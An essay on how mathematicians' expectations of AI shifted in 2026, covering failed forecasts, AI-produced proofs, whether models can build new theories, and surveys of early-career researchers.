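Mathematicians' opinions of AI changed so quickly in 2026 that any quotation has to be read with its date in mind. In December 2025, *The Social Proof*, based on interviews with 30 mathematicians, concluded that AI would help in the near term with literature searches, drafting and the occasional technical lemma, rather than by proving new theorems. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single result was a "world-beating breakthrough" and that nobody interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians.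 OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May.

Many of the 20 or so mathematicians interviewed in Philadelphia that summer for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were still optimistic about their own work. In September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). In October, Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that the quasi-Riemann result had seemed "complete science fiction". The group theorist Xiaolei Wu saw almost all the major open problems of the field on OpenAI's list, and had expected such a day to come about a year later.

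Most forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Daniel Litt, who had bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, conceded years early, in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. The same month, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, called models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In October, Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it a month later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before Alpöge and Claude proved it.

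A few people came closer. Avigad (2026), who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, wrote in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than mathematicians do. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, published *The fall of the theorem economy* in April. In it he imagined an AI lab spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The real proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

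The missed forecasts show that mathematicians underestimated how fast models would improve at proving theorems. They don't show why the models improved, since better reasoning would have surprised people as much as better use of the literature. But they are a reason to be cautious about any claim based on what models can't do yet, including the claim that models can't build theories.

### Theorems and theories

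The main remaining objection is that broad knowledge helps a model settle questions people have already posed but doesn't give it new definitions, frameworks or questions. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told The Washington Post (2026) that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling a conjecture from a box and trying to prove it. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes the part of mathematics that machines now produce as the "residue" of the work, not its product.

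Mathematicians raised this objection before they began losing ground to machines. Thurston wrote in 2010 that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves", and Bessis bases his essay on that remark.

In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, a February 2026 essay that Bessis quotes at length, Litt gave a version of this based on the models' proofs. He had studied the answers to First Proof's first round. In the human solutions, a reader could usually identify the main ideas and the obstacles, and the mathematicians had often developed useful new objects and terms, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Litt also raised a version of Patel's question, asking why models with such abilities weren't constantly proving amazing theorems.

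By autumn, models were proving such theorems, so they either had since gained whatever they lacked in February or didn't need it. Litt's observation about new objects and terms is harder to check because nobody has counted the useful definitions in AI-written papers.

Bessis draws his evidence from his own career. He regards his second-best theorem as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. One of those definitions later helped him settle a classical conjecture about groups generated by reflections, and that result established his reputation. He thinks the definitions were better mathematics than the theorem, although he got the credit for the theorem.

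Bessis argues that in the past, anyone who solved a famous conjecture had almost always found a new concept on the way, so rewarding theorems rewarded concepts too. If a model can solve such a conjecture without producing a new concept, the theorem is no longer evidence that anyone understands more than before.

### What coordinates added to geometry

René Descartes's coordinates, one of Bessis's examples, show what a new theory can do. Greek geometers wanted to construct, with ruler and compass, the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube. If the first cube has side 1, the second has side $\sqrt[3]{2}$. For about two thousand years, nobody found a construction or proved that none existed.

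In 1637 Descartes published a way of treating curves as equations. In modern terms, each point becomes a pair of numbers, and the old problem becomes a question about which numbers can occur:

1. A line has an equation of degree 1, such as $y=2x+1$, and a circle has one of degree 2, such as $x^2+y^2=1$.
2. To find where two of them cross, one never has to solve anything harder than a quadratic equation. Each construction step therefore needs only ordinary arithmetic and square roots.
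3. Adding a square root to a number field either leaves its degree unchanged or doubles it. Starting from the fractions, which have degree 1, the degree is always a power of 2.
4. The field that $\sqrt[3]{2}$ generates has degree 3. A field can contain it only if its own degree is a multiple of 3, and no power of 2 is.

So the construction is impossible, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837. Coordinates let mathematicians state the problem in a form that algebra could settle, though the proof also needed two more centuries of algebra. Coordinates also led to questions that the Greeks had no way to ask, such as what shapes equations of degree 3 describe.

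### Could models build theories?

The example also supports a reply to the objection. Geometry and algebra existed before Descartes, so his theory was itself a recombination, though a deeper one than applying a known theorem to another problem.

In a more recent case, Bessis found the definition he was proudest of, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in algebraic K-theory, an entirely different branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have detected the similarity early and finished the work before him. A definition that seems completely new to its author can therefore still be within reach of a model trained on more of the literature.

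However, a model would also have to recognise that the similarity was worth developing. A checker such as Lean can supply the reward for a proof, but the value of a definition becomes clear only from what people later do with it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist whom Bessis quotes, says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to find problems where progress requires a new concept. He spent years defining an object called a diamond, and found that much harder than the proofs. If he is right, models that work on thousands of problems should often reach points where a new concept is needed, but it is less clear whether they would create one.

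An experiment from October 2025 shows how a model can help with the early stages. Five mathematicians were looking for pairs of card orderings with the largest possible "d-invariant", a measure of how complicated the orderings between them are. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and improves them. Overnight it produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of 2, about five lines were enough. The group studied those cases and found that the orderings formed enormous high-dimensional cubes, a structure that mathematicians had overlooked for 50 years.

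AlphaEvolve did more than answer the question it was given, since nobody had asked it for cubes. But it was mathematicians who noticed the short program, recognised the cubes, saw that they mattered, and used them to pose a new question.

A second reply is that developers have mostly applied models to open problems, so the lack of new theories is only weak evidence that models can't build them. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, explains in *Math after AI* (August 2026) that developers choose open problems because solving one is the easiest way to show that they have done something new and interesting, and so to convince sceptics. He doesn't consider this the only or even the most important kind of contribution, and points out that Euclid is famous mainly for organising known results. But he warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing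 problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) likewise wrote in September that AI "arguably" still underperformed people at building theories and asking questions, but thought it unwise for universities to count on that. A month earlier, in *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) described a future in which models start doing both from 2029, though he presented this as a story about existing trends, not as a prediction. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Timothy Gowers predicted a similar but much slower change in 2000. He expected a "golden age" in which computers would do the routine work and leave the deeper ideas to mathematicians. He didn't expect it to last long, because computers would get good enough at proving theorems over the next century to revolutionise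 research completely.

The results of autumn 2026 also weaken a narrower objection, that models succeed only in fields like combinatorics, where problems are easy to state and need little theory. Wu was astonished that OpenAI's list included a complete solution of the Boone–Higman conjecture in group theory and a counterexample to the Borel conjecture in four-dimensional topology. Specialists in those fields spend years learning the theory. But mathematicians had posed both problems in existing terms, so these successes don't answer the broader objection.

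The chain of theta lifts that takes the place of repeated derivatives in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could turn out to be the beginning of a new theory, but it is too early to tell. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes Tao's hope that mathematicians will put more effort into giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Any new concepts in the Lean files may become visible only once someone has found that right proof.

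### Who supplies the next questions

Bessis calls the unused connections in the literature the "Overhang" and expects it to be gigantic. He also thinks models are uniquely well placed to exploit it, so he accepts much of the argument from breadth. But he worries that the supply will shrink if models use up connections without creating new ones. A person who connects two old ideas usually introduces new concepts and open problems, which make further connections possible.

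There are early signs that groups using AI are competing for the same part of the Overhang. In his August talk, Litt described three groups that proved Feige's 1/e conjecture, a problem in probability theory, almost simultaneously and in very similar ways. Two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. Litt also saw a "last mile" flavour in some AI results, which finish off a problem after deep recent work by other people. These results relied on that recent theory, not on forgotten papers. The groups may simply have chosen the same well-known problems, so this doesn't show that the Overhang is small.

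People still supply most of the new questions, but fewer may do so in future. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents expected it to be harder to get an academic post. According to DeepTech, more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research, and over half of those who used AI in their research didn't enjoy it.

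Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT say that the survey isn't rigorous. They distributed it through mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI's October release, which could have made later answers gloomier. Respondents who said they intend to leave may also end up staying. In another possible sign of decline, Litt reports that the numbers of questions and answers on MathOverflow have both fallen since the beginning of 2025, probably in large part because of AI. This drop may also leave future models with less written folklore to learn from.

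Some mathematicians now argue more about what people should decide than about what models can do. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to value judgement, vision and understanding over ownership of theorems. In December, after the Riemann proof, Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, complained that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and said he would rather they asked what they want to happen. That advice doesn't depend on the objection being right, because people could follow it even if models became better than people at posing questions.

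### How far to trust the witnesses

Experts are more reliable when they recognise an idea than when they call one new. Sauer needed to know only his own trick to identify it in OpenAI's solutions, but he would have had to know the whole literature to be sure that an idea had never been used before. If the argument from breadth is right about how little mathematicians read, their judgements about whether an idea is new deserve less trust than their judgements about where it came from, and Bessis's surprise about his own definition is an example.

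Even people who took part in the work can be unsure whose idea it was. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, and two colleagues worked with researchers at Google DeepMind on a problem in algebraic geometry. An AI system's proof of a simple case revealed a structure they hadn't seen, and they used it to work out how to prove a much more general result. Vakil asked whether the idea was "due to us" or to the model, and had no clear answer.

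Judgements of importance are useful because no computer check can provide them, but hindsight can distort them. Alex Kontorovich said a human author of the October work would have won "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, 2026). Wu noticed others insisting that the solved problems in their fields hadn't really been important. A ranking written before the solution appeared, like Bloom's list of top Erdős problems, is better evidence than either reaction. Early praise can also go beyond what anyone has read. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) referred to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 results three days after the release, too soon for anyone to have studied them all properly.

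Many of the best-informed mathematicians have ties to AI companies. Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method, predicted very impressive discoveries within a year, and a few months later took leave to work at OpenAI. Ken Ono had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math when he told students at Berkeley in September that their profession "might not even exist" when they graduated. People with such ties may still be right, and they can see models that outsiders can't. Litt gave his talk at a summit held at OpenAI, where the participants agreed to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, and he explained how progress might stall even then.

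University mathematicians have a stake in the question too, since their jobs and reputations depend on the value of proving theorems. Hagen (2026) therefore asks respondents to *Informal questionnaire for researchers* about their place in the research community and the economy as well as their opinions. The answers are public, so readers can compare respondents' views with their circumstances, but respondents may be less frank.

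In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) publicised an anonymous vote that has the opposite strengths. Voters must have published in a mathematics journal within the past five years. After answering each statement, they see how others voted on it, which could influence their later answers. The publication rule also excludes people who have finished a doctorate but whose first paper is still under review.
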